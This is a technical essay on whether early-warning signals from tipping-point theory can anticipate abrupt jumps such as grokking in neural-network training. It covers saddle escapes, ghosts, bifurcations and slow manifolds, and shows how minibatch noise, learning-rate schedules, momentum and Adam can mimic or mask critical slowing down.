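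A trained network's curvature can vary greatly by direction, and some directions are almost flat. Tian and colleagues connected independently trained networks for modular addition by paths along which accuracy never fell below 99.85 per cent. Along such a path, almost nothing pulls the weights back to where they were. Weight decay adds a weak pull, which increases the curvature by k. With k = 0.1, the weights relax even along a completely flat direction in about 33,000 steps, which is still a third of the schedule.

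The network as a whole is thus unlikely to be quasi-stationary, but some directions in its weight space may be, and a transition within those directions could still meet the theory's assumptions. A researcher would need to identify the directions involved in the transition and measure their relaxation times, because an average over all the weights would mix settled directions with ones that are still drifting.

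Adaptive optimizers can change these numbers by orders of magnitude. Under Adam, the relaxation time along a single weight is roughly √v/(ηh), where √v is the typical gradient. If √v is 0.001, a curvature of 0.01 gives a relaxation time of about 330 steps instead of 330,000. Whether the weight can keep up therefore can't be judged from curvature alone, and the answer can change during the run as the gradients grow or shrink. Adam rescales each weight separately, so, as Lavie and colleagues note, it can't fully even out the differences between steep and flat directions that combine several weights.

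Momentum can also affect relaxation times, depending on how it is defined. In one common form, a momentum of 0.9 multiplies the long-run step by ten and shortens slow relaxation times by the same factor. Adam uses a normalised form that leaves the long-run step unchanged. AdamW, the version of Adam in Verma's experiments, applies weight decay separately from the rescaled gradient, so the nominal relaxation time for a flat direction stays at 1/(ηk).

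Adam's running average of squared gradients, v, also has a timescale, about 1,000 steps at the common setting of β₂ = 0.999. It is nearly constant while a direction relaxes over 50 steps, but adjusts quickly compared with a direction that takes 20,000. If a direction relaxes in around 1,000 steps, v changes at a similar speed, and a single rate cannot describe the recovery.

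## Abrupt learning without a slow driver

A system can stay on a plateau for a long time and then change suddenly without crossing any threshold. *Long transients in ecology* (Morozov, Abbott and colleagues, 2020) describes a model population that swings widely for dozens of generations and then changes quickly to much smaller swings, although every parameter is constant. This is a long transient, a state that appears stable for a long time and then ends by itself. The sudden change can look just like a tipping point, but it calls for a different response because there is no outside change to reverse. Grokking with constant training settings could be a long transient.

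### Two weights and a saddle

The simplest example is a network that multiplies its input by two weights, w₁ and w₂. Its output is correct when their product s equals a target a, and its loss is ½(a − s)². With very small steps, gradient descent follows

dw₁/dt = w₂(a − s)

dw₂/dt = w₁(a − s)

Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. If the two weights start equal, the product follows

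ds/dt = 2s(a − s)

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived this equation for networks without nonlinear units, where each independent pattern in the data has its own product and target. Solving it gives the time that s needs to get from s₀ to s₁:

t = (1/2a) ln[s₁(a − s₀) / (s₀(a − s₁))]

For a = 1, the product reaches half its target after about 4.6 time units if it starts at 0.0001, and after about 9.2 if it starts at 0.00000001. The rise from 10 to 90 per cent of the target takes about 2.2 time units in both cases. A smaller starting value therefore lengthens the plateau without slowing the rise. In the run with the smaller starting value, the loss is still within 2 per cent of its initial value after 6.9 time units, which is three quarters of the time the product takes to reach half its target.

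Nothing outside the network changes during this run. The equilibria at s = 0 and s = a exist throughout, and the network starts close to the unstable one. In terms of the two weights, that equilibrium is a saddle, which attracts in some directions and repels in others. A difference between the weights shrinks at rate a, while a shift of both in the same direction grows at rate a.

A small disturbance to s grows or decays at the rate 2a − 4s. On the plateau this is almost exactly 2a, so disturbances grow at a nearly constant rate. The rate falls to zero only when s reaches a/2, in the middle of the jump, and disturbances decay after that. Because disturbances don't decay on the plateau, there is no recovery rate that could fall before the jump.

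The spread between seeds still increases. Suppose two runs start at s = 0.0001 and s = 0.0002. The gap between them widens from 0.0001 to a maximum of about 0.17 during the jump, then closes as both runs reach the target. The variance between replicates would therefore climb to a peak at the transition, much as tipping theory predicts for a weakening equilibrium. The ratio between the runs is a better clue because it stays close to 2 for most of the plateau, as expected from growth at a constant rate.

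Noise within a single run can mislead in the same way. If random kicks of strength σ act along the growing direction, the variance after time t is σ²(e^(2at) − 1)/(2a). For a = 1 and t = 3, this is about 201σ². A researcher who assumed a stable equilibrium, where the variance is σ²/(2α), would infer a recovery rate α of 0.0025 and conclude that a fold was near. Autocorrelation can help distinguish the two cases. Near a fold, regressing each value on the previous one gives a coefficient that approaches 1 from below, while near a saddle the coefficient is above 1 from the start. The difference may be hard to see in a short record, especially after detrending.

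The jump is still predictable. In *Early warning signs for saddle-escape transitions in complex networks*, Kuehn, Zschaler and Gross (2014) propose tracking the logarithm of the distance a system moves between measurements. This logarithm falls linearly as the system approaches a saddle and rises linearly as it leaves, and the slope of the rise estimates the growth rate. On a simulated saddle with a growth rate of 0.5, their method gave estimates of 0.51 and 0.57 for the two variables. The method can't give a warning before the escape has begun, but the escape starts slowly, so a warning can still come before the jump.

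In the two-weight model, a forecaster could predict when s will reach its halfway point by extrapolating the logarithm of s. If s is 0.0001 at time 0 and 0.00074 at time 1, a straight line through the logarithms puts the halfway point at time 4.3, and the true value is 4.6. The loss changes by only about 0.1 per cent between those two readings, so the forecaster would have to measure s or something that grows with it.

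A single run can also contain several such jumps. A pattern's learning time is roughly inversely proportional to its target a. Starting from 0.0001, a pattern with target 1 reaches half its target at time 4.6, and a pattern with target 0.5 at time 8.5. The loss then falls in steps even though every setting is constant. Saxe and colleagues found similar curves in networks with nonlinear units on one task, but expected the similarity to depend on the problem. They also note that in linear networks every equilibrium worse than the best solution is a saddle. A plateau in such a network is therefore never a state in which the weights have settled permanently.

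### The ghost of an equilibrium

A plateau can also come from an equilibrium that is absent but would appear if a parameter changed slightly. Consider the fold equation again, with the sign of x reversed:

dx/dt = x² + r

The two equilibria exist only when r is negative. If r is positive but small, x still moves slowly near zero, where its speed is close to r. This slow region is called a ghost. Starting from zero, x takes π/(2√r) time units to reach infinity, or about 157 units for r = 0.0001 and 15.7 for r = 0.01.

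Koch and Nandan (2026), in *Generalized saddle-node ghosts and their composite structures in dynamical systems*, define a ghost as a point that meets three conditions: the system's speed has a nonzero minimum there, no trajectory stays nearby forever, and a change of parameters would turn the point into the merged equilibrium of a fold. Most long transients probably meet the first two conditions, so identifying a ghost depends on finding the fold at nearby parameter values.

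Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *A ghost mechanism*, used this equation as a model of a recurrent network that has to wait before it responds. In each trial, x starts at zero, and the output switches from 0 to 1 when x passes a high threshold. The correct output is 0 until time T and 1 from T to 2T. The only trainable parameter is r, which sets the time of the switch. In the limit of a very high threshold and a sharp switch, the loss is

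L(r) = |T − π/(2√r)| for r ≥ r*/4, and L(r) = T for smaller r

where r* = π²/(4T²) is the best value, about 0.00025 for T = 100.

In the example, training starts at r = 10r*, where the output switches at time 32 and the loss is 68. The gradient is π/(4r^(3/2)) in size, so it grows as r falls and is 32 times larger at r* than at the start. The loss therefore takes about 90 per cent of the waiting time to fall from 68 to 50, and only the last 10 per cent to fall from 50 to nearly zero. With a learning rate of 10⁻¹⁰, the drop came around epoch 1,500. The value of r never changed sign, so no equilibrium appeared or disappeared.

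The ghost slows x within a trial, while the drop in the loss happens over many epochs as r changes. Before the drop, r moves steadily downhill and is never at equilibrium, so there is no recovery rate to estimate from its random variation. The gap between two runs that start with slightly different r also widens about 32-fold by the time they reach r*.

A learning rate that is too high causes a different failure. Near r*, the gradient is about 2T³/π². If one step lowers r by more than three quarters of r*, r ends up below r*/4. The output then switches only after the trial ends, so the loss is flat and learning stops. For T = 100, this happens at learning rates above about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰.

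Dinc and colleagues then tested recurrent networks of 100 units, with connections restricted so that one variable described the activity. At a low learning rate, a ghost formed before the loss dropped, and they found exactly one equilibrium after every epoch, both before and after the drop. At a higher learning rate, a network went through a fold bifurcation and got stuck with a gradient close to zero. Of 100 networks trained at one learning rate, 74 learned the task at some point and 54 ended up stuck, so at least 28 learned it and then lost it. The stuck networks recovered when the researchers made the switch in the output less sharp.

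The task in these experiments requires waiting, so a ghost is a natural solution. When Dinc and colleagues removed the restriction on the connections, the loss fell more gradually, although some networks still got stuck. The ghost model proves that abrupt learning can occur without a bifurcation, but it is weaker evidence about how often large networks learn this way.

### Bifurcations in recurrent networks

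Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, found that real bifurcations cause jumps in the loss of recurrent networks. They studied piecewise linear networks, whose activity follows a different linear rule in each region of its possible values. For these networks, they proved that the gradient of the loss goes to infinity in one type of bifurcation, where an equilibrium or repeating cycle runs off to infinity while its recovery rate falls to zero. They also proved that the gradient vanishes in a border collision, where an equilibrium or cycle reaches the boundary between two regions and changes its behaviour or disappears.

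"Bifurcations and Loss Jumps in RNN Training" introduces an algorithm that locates equilibria and cycles exactly, and uses it to follow networks during training. In an example with two trainable parameters, the loss jumped when training crossed a bifurcation. Another network, with 272 parameters, was learning to reproduce voltage recordings from a rodent neuron. It was already producing realistic signals when a bifurcation made its activity diverge, and the loss rose steeply. A training method that pulls the network's activity towards the recorded data avoided such bifurcations and gave a smooth loss curve.

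These results are compatible with the ghost model. In the neuron example, the bifurcation destroyed an ability the network already had. In the experiments of Dinc and colleagues, a bifurcation also led to failure, while the improvement happened without one. But learning can't always avoid bifurcations, because a network with only one stable state needs a bifurcation to acquire the second state required to store a yes-or-no answer indefinitely. Eisenmann and colleagues expect most recurrent networks to go through several bifurcations as they learn a task. They also cite an earlier study that looked for a link between bifurcations and jumps in performance and found none.

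Even a real bifurcation with a slow driver may give no warning. A border collision in one dimension illustrates this:

new z = 0.5z + h when z is positive

new z = 2z + h when z is negative

For positive h there is a stable equilibrium at 2h and an unstable one at −h. They meet and vanish as h falls to zero, as in a fold. But a small disturbance at the stable equilibrium halves at every step, however close h is to zero. The relaxation time therefore stays constant until the equilibrium disappears, and neither variance nor autocorrelation would rise if the noise were weak enough to keep the state positive. Many networks use piecewise-linear units, so this exception to critical slowing down may matter more in machine learning than in ecology.

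### Slow manifolds and grokking

Some accounts of grokking do contain a slow variable and a fast one. They build on Neil Fenichel's theorem that, when ε is small enough, trajectories settle onto a slow manifold close to the stable part of the curve of equilibria.

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, apply this to a simple classifier. Each input contains one weak feature that determines the label, with strength ε, and d random features that have nothing to do with it. In a finite training set, some random features happen to correlate with the labels, which allows the network to fit much of the training data without the useful feature. One set of weights, w, multiplies the random features, and two further weights, u and v, multiply the useful one. Let θ = εuv, so that θ = 1 means the network has fully learned the useful feature. If u and v start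 equal and there is no weight decay, training follows

dw/dt = (1 − θ)c − Bw

dθ/dt = 2εθ(1 − θ − c·w)

where B holds the correlations among the random features and c their chance correlations with the labels. When ε is small, w settles while θ has hardly moved. Substituting the settled value of w leaves

dθ/dt = 2εqθ(1 − θ)

where q is the share of the labels' variance that the random features can't fit, about 1 − d/n for n training examples. This is the equation of the two-weight model with a slower clock. Fitting the random features raises training accuracy early on, and the slow growth of θ then delays the rise in test accuracy.

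With 400 examples, 360 random features and ε = 0.01, θ grows on a timescale of 500 time units. Test accuracy is only about 63 per cent when θ = 0.5, and reaches 95 per cent when θ is about 0.83. If θ starts at 0.001, reaching 95 per cent accuracy takes about 4,250 time units, and each tenfold reduction in the starting value, θ₀, adds about 1,150. Experiments confirmed that this time grows linearly with log(1/θ₀).

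This model has much of the structure that tipping theory needs. The coefficient of the useful feature, θ, acts as a slow driver of w, and w would settle if θ were frozen. But w recovers from disturbances at rates that depend only on B, which does not contain θ, so if the noise were steady, the variance and autocorrelation of w would stay the same throughout grokking. A slow driver produces early-warning statistics only if it makes the equilibrium less stable, and in this model θ just moves the equilibrium.

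The timescales are also less cleanly separated than the theory suggests. By a standard formula for random matrices, the slowest recovery rate of w is about (1 − √(d/n))², which gives a relaxation time of about 380 for d = 360 features and n = 400 examples. That is close to the 500 time units of θ, so w is quasi-stationary in most directions but not all. The slowest rate approaches zero as d approaches n, but d/n is fixed within a run, so this slowing down would appear only in a comparison of separate runs.

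Grokking in this model does not need weight decay, and too much prevents it. With weight decay k, a small θ changes at the rate 2(εq − k), so the memorising state is stable when k exceeds εq. A researcher who lowered k slowly towards εq would see critical slowing down. Once k fell below εq, however, the new equilibrium would be at θ = 1 − k/(εq), which rises continuously from zero. The slowing down would therefore not signal a jump in the equilibrium, and a network that kept up with the equilibrium would improve gradually. The same model can also jump without slowing down first.

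In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) proposes that grokking involves a loss of stability. Xu trained small transformers on six arithmetic operations and observed grokking on four. In the runs that grokked, a single direction accounted for 68 to 83 per cent of the variation in the attention weights during training. To measure curvature, Xu took gradient steps on two minibatches in both orders and compared the results, which would be identical if the gradients did not depend on the weights. The difference grew strongly before test accuracy rose, and it lay almost entirely outside the main directions in which the weights moved. Xu interprets this as the weights being confined to a slow manifold while curvature builds up in the directions across it, after which weight decay pushes the network through a bifurcation to a solution that generalises.

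Interventions support parts of this account. When Xu confined the gradient to 16 learned directions from step 500 onwards, none of 12 runs grokked. Confining it to 16 random directions also prevented grokking, which is unsurprising because the network has 290,000 weights. When the confinement was only partial, however, only the learned directions clearly delayed grokking. Xu also repeatedly perturbed the weights by 50 to 500 times the size of a gradient step, either along the direction of the order effect or along random directions. All 27 runs still grokked at about the usual time.

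Large kicks did not hasten the escape, which suggests that the kicked directions were not close to losing stability. The recovery rate may still have been falling, because the time of grokking does not show how quickly each kick decayed. The growth in curvature does not establish that the rate fell, since under plain gradient descent higher curvature speeds up recovery as long as it stays well below the 2/η limit. Xu's measurements show that the surroundings of the path change before grokking, but the bifurcation remains a conjecture. Xu calls the learned subspace "invariant" only as a description of the data, whereas Gning and Dohmatob derive their slow manifold from the equations.

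### A critical state without tuning

Some systems reach a critical state without anyone tuning a parameter, which physicists call self-organised criticality. If sand falls onto a pile one grain at a time, the pile steepens until avalanches of many sizes keep its slope near a critical value. In *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, Wang (2026) claims that grokking is a brief critical state of this kind.

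Wang saved gradients during training and placed their entries on the nodes of an artificial network. Every entry above a threshold passed part of its value to its neighbours, which could push them over the threshold too. The size of an avalanche was the number of these events. Wang fitted the size of the largest avalanche to N^D, where N is the number of weights. For modular addition, D averaged 1.12 before grokking and 0.92 after it, crossing 1 close to the transition. In runs that did not grok, D stayed above 1. In a second task, which has only four inputs and no separate test data, D rose past 1 when the network learned.

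The evidence for a critical state is indirect. Random gradients with no correlations also give D = 1, so Wang's case depends on when D crosses 1. Each estimate of D combines networks of several sizes, and the crossing is visible only when Wang aligns them by the epoch at which each one grokked. Wang also calculated the avalanches from saved gradients, so their size does not show how long the weights would take to recover from a disturbance. Even if D marks the transition, this would not imply critical slowing down. The tendency of sharpness to rise to 2/η and hover there is a closer match to the sandpile, because 2/η is a known stability limit and a feedback returns the network to it.

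### What a disturbance would do before the jump

These mechanisms can produce similar learning curves, but they differ in how the system responds to a small disturbance.

| Mechanism | A small disturbance before the jump | What lengthens the plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Fold bifurcation with a slow driver | Decays, and takes longer to do so as the fold approaches | A slower driver |
| Saddle escape | Decays in some directions and grows in others, at constant rates | A start closer to the saddle |
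| Ghost | Decays more and more slowly on the way in, then grows on the way out | Parameters closer to the fold |
| Slow transient along a stable manifold | Decays at a steady rate across the manifold; a shift along it mainly changes the timing | Slower movement along the manifold |

The ghost is the hardest to tell from a fold with a slow driver, because its recovery rate also falls to zero. In the equation dx/dt = x² + r, a disturbance decays at the rate −2x while x is negative. With r = 0.0001, this rate falls from 0.2 at x = −0.1 to 0.02 at x = −0.01, which would be a useful warning because about 236 time units then remain before x reaches infinity. However, a single time series would contain too few independent fluctuations to show the trend, since the fall takes only about 69 time units and the relaxation time at the end of it is 50. A researcher would need many replicates to detect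 it.

The categories can also overlap. In the model of Gning and Dohmatob, the memorising state is a saddle on a slow manifold. A disturbance to w decays at steady rates, while a disturbance to θ grows exponentially. The system would therefore look stable to someone who followed only w, even when θ showed an escape already under way.

The length of the plateau is another test of whether a network settled before the jump. If it had, its initial weights would have little effect on the timing, because settling erases the differences between starting points. In a saddle escape, each tenfold reduction in the initial distance from the saddle adds the same amount of time. Near a ghost, reducing r by a factor of 100 makes the passage ten times longer.

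Noise makes these comparisons harder. *Nonequilibrium Transient Centers in Continuous-Time Systems* (2026) notes that noise can shorten the time a system spends near a ghost, or produce apparent long transients by knocking the system from one stable state to another. *Ghost channels and ghost cycles guiding long transients in dynamical systems* (2023) argues that sequences of ghosts give more reliable transients under noise than sequences of saddles do. If the noise were the same in every run, a large spread in the timing of a jump would therefore fit a saddle better than a ghost.

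The most direct test would be to take several checkpoints from the plateau, make two copies of each, disturb one copy slightly and train both on the same minibatches. The distance between the copies would show whether the disturbance shrinks or grows, and how fast. The test would have to be repeated in several directions, because a random disturbance in a network with 290,000 weights has only a very small component along any single escape direction. If the disturbance decayed more slowly at each successive checkpoint, that would suggest a fold or a ghost. Holding the suspected driver constant would then distinguish the two, because it would stop the approach to a fold but not the passage through a ghost.

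## Minibatch noise and changing optimizer settings

Early-warning statistics need noise, because a settled system without noise has no fluctuations to measure. The theory also assumes that this noise is steady, fast and independent from one moment to the next. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, point out that it is often unclear how to check such assumptions. They are easier to check in training than in a lake, because the researcher controls the sampling procedure that produces the noise.

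### Where the noise comes from

The gradient of a minibatch equals the full-data gradient plus an error. If the training program draws each of the B examples independently, the error averages zero, and its variance along any one direction is

s² = (average squared gradient of single examples − squared average gradient) / B

Quadrupling the batch size cuts s² to a quarter, which halves the typical gradient error s. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) derives the same square-root rule for noise in many dimensions. Minibatch noise moves the weights by about ηs in one step, where η is the learning rate.

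This noise is fast, since every step uses a new minibatch. Whether it is independent from step to step depends on how the program samples the data. Most programs shuffle the data and work through all of it before shuffling again, and Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* that this makes consecutive updates correlated. If the weights barely move during one pass, the errors of its M minibatches add up to zero, so any two of them have a correlation of −1/(M − 1). Verma's grokking runs had roughly ten minibatches per pass, which would give −0.11. For a language model that sees each text only once, the correlation is practically zero.

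The assumption that the noise stays steady is the weak point. *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (2021) notes that the noise vanishes when a network reaches zero training loss, because every example's gradient is then zero. With a squared-error loss, each example's gradient is proportional to its error, so the gradient noise variance s² is roughly proportional to the loss. If the loss falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the variance of the weights falls about a hundredfold without any change in stability. *A Theoretical Analysis of Noise Geometry in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) also treats the noise as dependent on position in weight space and zero at a global minimum.

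This is a problem for grokking, because the plateau comes after the network has fitted its training data, when minibatch noise is weak. Weight decay maintains some noise by keeping the weights slightly away from a perfect fit. Training on ordinary text also maintains some noise, because the same words can have different continuations.

The noise can also grow before a jump. In the two-weight network from the previous section, each example changes P, the product of the weights (previously written s), by about 2ηP(a − P)z². If the inputs z vary in size, random variation in z² causes noise in P proportional to P(a − P). For a target a of 1, this noise is 2,500 times stronger at P = 0.5 than at P = 0.0001. The variance would therefore rise before the jump even if the growth rate of disturbances stayed the same.

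Random errors in the labels add a second term, proportional to P, which remains after P reaches its target. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) derives the exact noise for deeper linear networks and finds the same two parts. In its analysis, the weights settle at a point when the labels are clean, but label errors keep them fluctuating.

The noise also differs between directions and tends to be stronger where the loss is steeper. *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Score Matching in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports this correlation in several layers of diffusion models, which generate data by learning to reverse a gradual addition of noise. Total noise and total curvature both fell as these models trained. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, note that a system with such noise need not reach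 the kind of equilibrium a physical system reaches at a fixed temperature. Some studies that Ignashin and colleagues cite also found heavy-tailed noise, in which very large kicks are much more common than in a Gaussian distribution. A few such kicks can account for most of the variance in a short record.

### A learning-rate cut that looks like slowing down

Let x be the distance of one weight from a minimum with curvature h. A step of gradient descent with minibatch noise gives

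x(t+1) = (1 − ηh)x(t) + ηξ(t)

where ξ is independent noise with variance s². A fraction 1 − ηh of the distance survives each step, so this is the autocorrelation between successive steps. To find the variance V, square both sides and average:

V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²s²

V = ηs² / [h(2 − ηh)]

*Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Liu, Ziyin and Ueda, 2020) derives the general version for many weights. This version requires only that the noise have finite variance, so the noise need not be Gaussian.

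The table starts from η = 0.1 and h = 2, so that ηh = 0.2.

| Change | Autocorrelation | Variance relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 1 |
| η falls tenfold | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| h falls tenfold | 0.98 | 9.1 |
| h and s² both fall tenfold | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| h falls tenfold and s² a hundredfold | 0.98 | 0.09 |

In the second row, the minimum is unchanged. A disturbance takes about 50 steps to decay instead of 4.5, but only because each step is shorter. Recovery is about as fast as before when measured in steps multiplied by the learning rate. In the third row, the minimum has become flatter. The autocorrelation is the same in both rows, so relying on it alone would produce a false warning whenever a schedule lowered the learning rate.

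Variance distinguishes these two cases. When autocorrelation rises, the curvature is falling if variance also rises, and the learning rate is falling if variance drops. This holds only if s² stays constant. In the last row, the minimum has become flatter and the noise has shrunk, and the result is identical to that of a learning-rate cut.

Morr, Riechers and colleagues (2023), in *Anticipating critical transitions in multidimensional systems driven by time- and state-dependent noise*, simulated such a case by moving a system towards a real fold while reducing the noise strength from 0.2 to 0.06. The autocorrelation rose but the variance fell, so an observer could easily have concluded that there was no warning.

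The fourth row may be the closest to a real network. Theorists often assume that s² is proportional to h near a minimum, so that s² = γh. The variance is then ηγ/(2 − ηh), which hardly depends on curvature when ηh is small. Liu and colleagues call the assumption somewhat crude, but the prediction has some experimental support.

Ignashin and colleagues trained a language model with 6.6 million weights to a point near a minimum and started 50 noisy runs from there. They measured the spread between the runs along the 20 steepest directions, at learning rates of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01. The spread levelled off at a value that grew in proportion to the learning rate and was nearly the same for all 20 directions, although their curvatures differed. The experiment compared different directions at one point, so it does not prove that the variance would stay flat while one direction lost its curvature.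 Still, the result is a reason not to rely on a large rise in variance as a warning. Boettner and Boers (2022), in *Critical slowing down in dynamical systems driven by nonstationary correlated noise*, recommend requiring a rise in both statistics, but that rule would miss the loss of stability in the fourth row.

In nearly flat directions, where h is close to zero, the variance keeps growing by about η²s² per step, so replicates drift apart steadily even though nothing is losing stability. Ignashin and colleagues confirmed that replicates stay confined in some directions and spread in others, using a smaller model for which they could compute all the curvatures.

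### The wrong sign near the upper limit

A minimum usually loses stability when the curvature h falls to zero. Gradient descent also becomes unstable when h rises to 2/η, a limit the curvature often approaches without any change in settings. The next table shows the one-weight model as h moves from one limit to the other at a fixed learning rate η. Its last column gives the variance from the corresponding stochastic differential equation, which treats training as continuous motion with random forcing.

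| ηh | Autocorrelation, one step | Autocorrelation, two steps | Variance (in units of η²s²) | Variance in continuous time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 25.3 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.8 | −0.80 | 0.64 | 2.8 | 0.28 |
| 1.98 | −0.98 | 0.96 | 25.3 | 0.25 |

Recovery is slow near both limits. Near the upper limit, the weight lands on alternate sides of the minimum, so the autocorrelation between successive steps approaches −1, and an alarm set to trigger near +1 would miss the slowdown. The autocorrelation over two steps approaches +1 at both limits, so it is the safer statistic if the researcher has measurements from every step.

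Variance and autocorrelation both fall as ηh rises from 0.2 to 1. The same happens in ecological models when the basin of attraction (the range of states from which the system can recover) narrows. In *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, Titus, Gelbaum and Watson (2019) calculated that narrowing such a basin by a factor of k, without making it shallower, has the same effect on the risk of escape as speeding up time by a factor of k².

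Titus and colleagues simulated a population with shrinking territory. Variance and autocorrelation fell by more than half, and all 5,000 simulated populations died out. They acknowledge that the falling statistics would be a false alarm if the basin gets deeper as it narrows. In training, a steepening minimum is therefore ambiguous unless we know how ηh compares with 2 and whether the barrier around the minimum has changed.

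As the last column of the table shows, stochastic differential equations give values that are about 10 per cent too low at ηh = 0.2 and too low by a factor of ten at 1.8. In this simple form, they also set no upper limit on ηh. Making the noise depend on position, as *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (2026) does, fixes a different problem. In the 2026 paper on saddle-to-saddle training, position-dependent noise gave a more accurate model of deep linear networks than constant noise, but the real algorithm still takes discrete steps.

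Ignashin and colleagues found a further error in the standard equation. Each minibatch has its own curvature as well as its own gradient, and this random curvature can destabilise the weights. Suppose the curvature varies between minibatches with a standard deviation of c times its mean h. From their formula, the variance stays finite only if

ηh < 2/(1 + c²)

For c = 1 the limit is ηh = 1, half the usual value. At that point the variance grows without bound, although the autocorrelation is zero and so not close to +1 or −1. The standard continuous equation would still predict a finite variance up to ηh = 2.

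### Warmup, decay and batch size

Many training runs raise the learning rate from near zero during warmup, then lower it gradually. With h = 2 and constant noise, a warmup from η = 0.001 to 0.1 reduces the autocorrelation from 0.998 to 0.80 and multiplies the variance by about 110. A later decay to 0.01 raises the autocorrelation to 0.98 and divides the variance by 11. An ordinary schedule can therefore produce both warning signs, rising variance during warmup and rising autocorrelation during decay, while the minimum stays the same.

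Warmup can also cause a real loss of stability, because raising the learning rate η lowers the curvature limit 2/η. A direction with curvature h = 190 is far from the limit at η = 0.001, where ηh is 0.19. At η = 0.01 it is at 95 per cent of the limit, with an autocorrelation of −0.9. The learning rate is an outside driver in this case, and holding it fixed would stop the direction from getting closer to the limit if the curvature stayed the same.

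Changing the batch size affects only s², so in this model it changes the variance but not the autocorrelation. Changing the batch size and learning rate together is more misleading. *The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD* (2023) shows that noise has a similar influence on the training curve at different learning rates if its size s grows as 1/√η, which a researcher can arrange by reducing the batch size in proportion to the learning rate. If both fall tenfold, the autocorrelation in the example rises to 0.98 and the variance falls by only 9 per cent. The fourth row of the first table has the same values, but there the minimum had become flatter.

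The variance also takes time to adjust to new settings. In a direction with a relaxation time of 10,000 steps, the variance takes about 15,000 steps to complete 95 per cent of the change. If the learning rate falls throughout a run of 100,000 steps, the variance in that direction always partly reflects earlier settings.

### Momentum and inertia

Momentum adds a fraction μ of the previous movement to each step. In the one-weight model this gives

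x(t+1) = (1 + μ − ηh)x(t) − μx(t−1) + ηξ(t)

and the autocorrelation becomes 1 − ηh/(1 + μ). At ηh = 0.2, raising μ from 0 to 0.9 increases the autocorrelation from 0.80 to 0.89. According to the formula of Liu and colleagues, the variance rises 9.5-fold. Both signs of critical slowing down appear, and the curvature has not changed.

Momentum does slow recovery in this example. A disturbance now oscillates around the minimum, and its amplitude takes about 19 steps to shrink to a third, compared with 4.5 steps without momentum. But for μ = 0.9, this decay time is the same for every value of ηh between about 0.0026 and 3.8. If the curvature falls tenfold from its starting value, disturbances therefore decay no more slowly, yet converting the autocorrelation into a relaxation time with the usual formula gives an increase from 9 steps to 94. The autocorrelation does reflect the fall in curvature,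 but the conversion is wrong because the formula leaves out inertia.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen analysed the same effect in a physical system with inertia and friction as it approached a fold. Such a system can oscillate around its equilibrium until it is fairly close to the threshold. Its autocorrelation is always higher than it would be without inertia, and under strong friction the autocorrelation is so close to 1 from the start that any rise is hard to detect. As the system approaches the fold, the variance of its position grows without limit while the variance of its velocity stays constant.

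The velocity corresponds to the size of the weight updates, which is easy to record during training. In the one-weight model with small ηh, the variance of a single update is about η²s²/(1 − μ²), which does not depend on the curvature. Update sizes would therefore give no warning that a minimum is becoming flatter, but they are useful as a running measurement of the noise.

### Adaptive step sizes

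When noise makes up most of the gradient, the √v by which Adam divides each step is close to s. Leaving out momentum and assuming that v has had time to adjust, the one-weight model becomes

x(t+1) = (1 − ηh/s)x(t) + ηξ(t)/s

The kicks are now about η in size at any noise level, and the noise level instead affects the speed of recovery. If ηh/s starts at 0.2, cutting the batch size to a quarter doubles s, which raises the autocorrelation from 0.80 to 0.90 and nearly doubles the variance. Under plain gradient descent, the same change would have quadrupled the variance and left the autocorrelation at 0.80.

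With Adam, then, a change in the noise alone can produce both classical warning signs at a constant learning rate. As a network fits its data, the noise shrinks and both signs reverse. If s halves, the autocorrelation drops to 0.60 and the variance falls by 44 per cent, as they would if the minimum had become steeper. If s falls tenfold, ηh/s reaches 2 and the weight is at the stability limit. Fong and Yang found the same growth of effective steps in their analysis of Adam.

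### Noise with a memory

Noise that persists from one step to the next is a further source of false alarms. It can arise in training if neighbouring minibatches contain similar material, for example consecutive pages of one book. Suppose a fraction p of the weight's displacement survives each step and the noise has an autocorrelation of q. Boettner and Boers give the autocorrelation of the weight as

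(p + q) / (1 + pq)

For p = 0.8, increasing q from 0 to 0.6 raises the lag-1 autocorrelation from 0.80 to 0.95. The variance also rises 4.4-fold if the fresh random part of the noise stays the same size, so requiring both statistics to rise does not prevent a false alarm. In Boettner and Boers' simulations of a system that never lost stability, such a change in the noise caused false alarms in nearly 100 per cent of cases, and longer records made the problem worse.

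Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen show that the warning signs before a real fold persist under correlated noise, with variance still growing without limit and autocorrelation still approaching 1. Variance rises even more steeply than with independent noise, but successive measurements provide less new information, so the researcher needs a longer window to establish the rise. *Warning signs for non-Markovian bifurcations* (2021) and *Impact of spinning on the early-warning signs in non-Markovian stochastic systems* (2026) extend the theory to other kinds of noise with memory.

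Boettner and Boers also derived an estimator that separates p from q. It first fits the ordinary autocorrelation, then measures how much autocorrelation remains in the residuals. These two numbers determine the sum and product of p and q, and solving a quadratic equation then gives p and q. In the example, the sum is 1.4 and the product is 0.48, so the values are 0.8 and 0.6. The equation does not determine which value belongs to the state and which to the noise, so the researcher has to know which of the two is more persistent. In their tests, the estimator produced no excess false alarms but missed a few more transitions.

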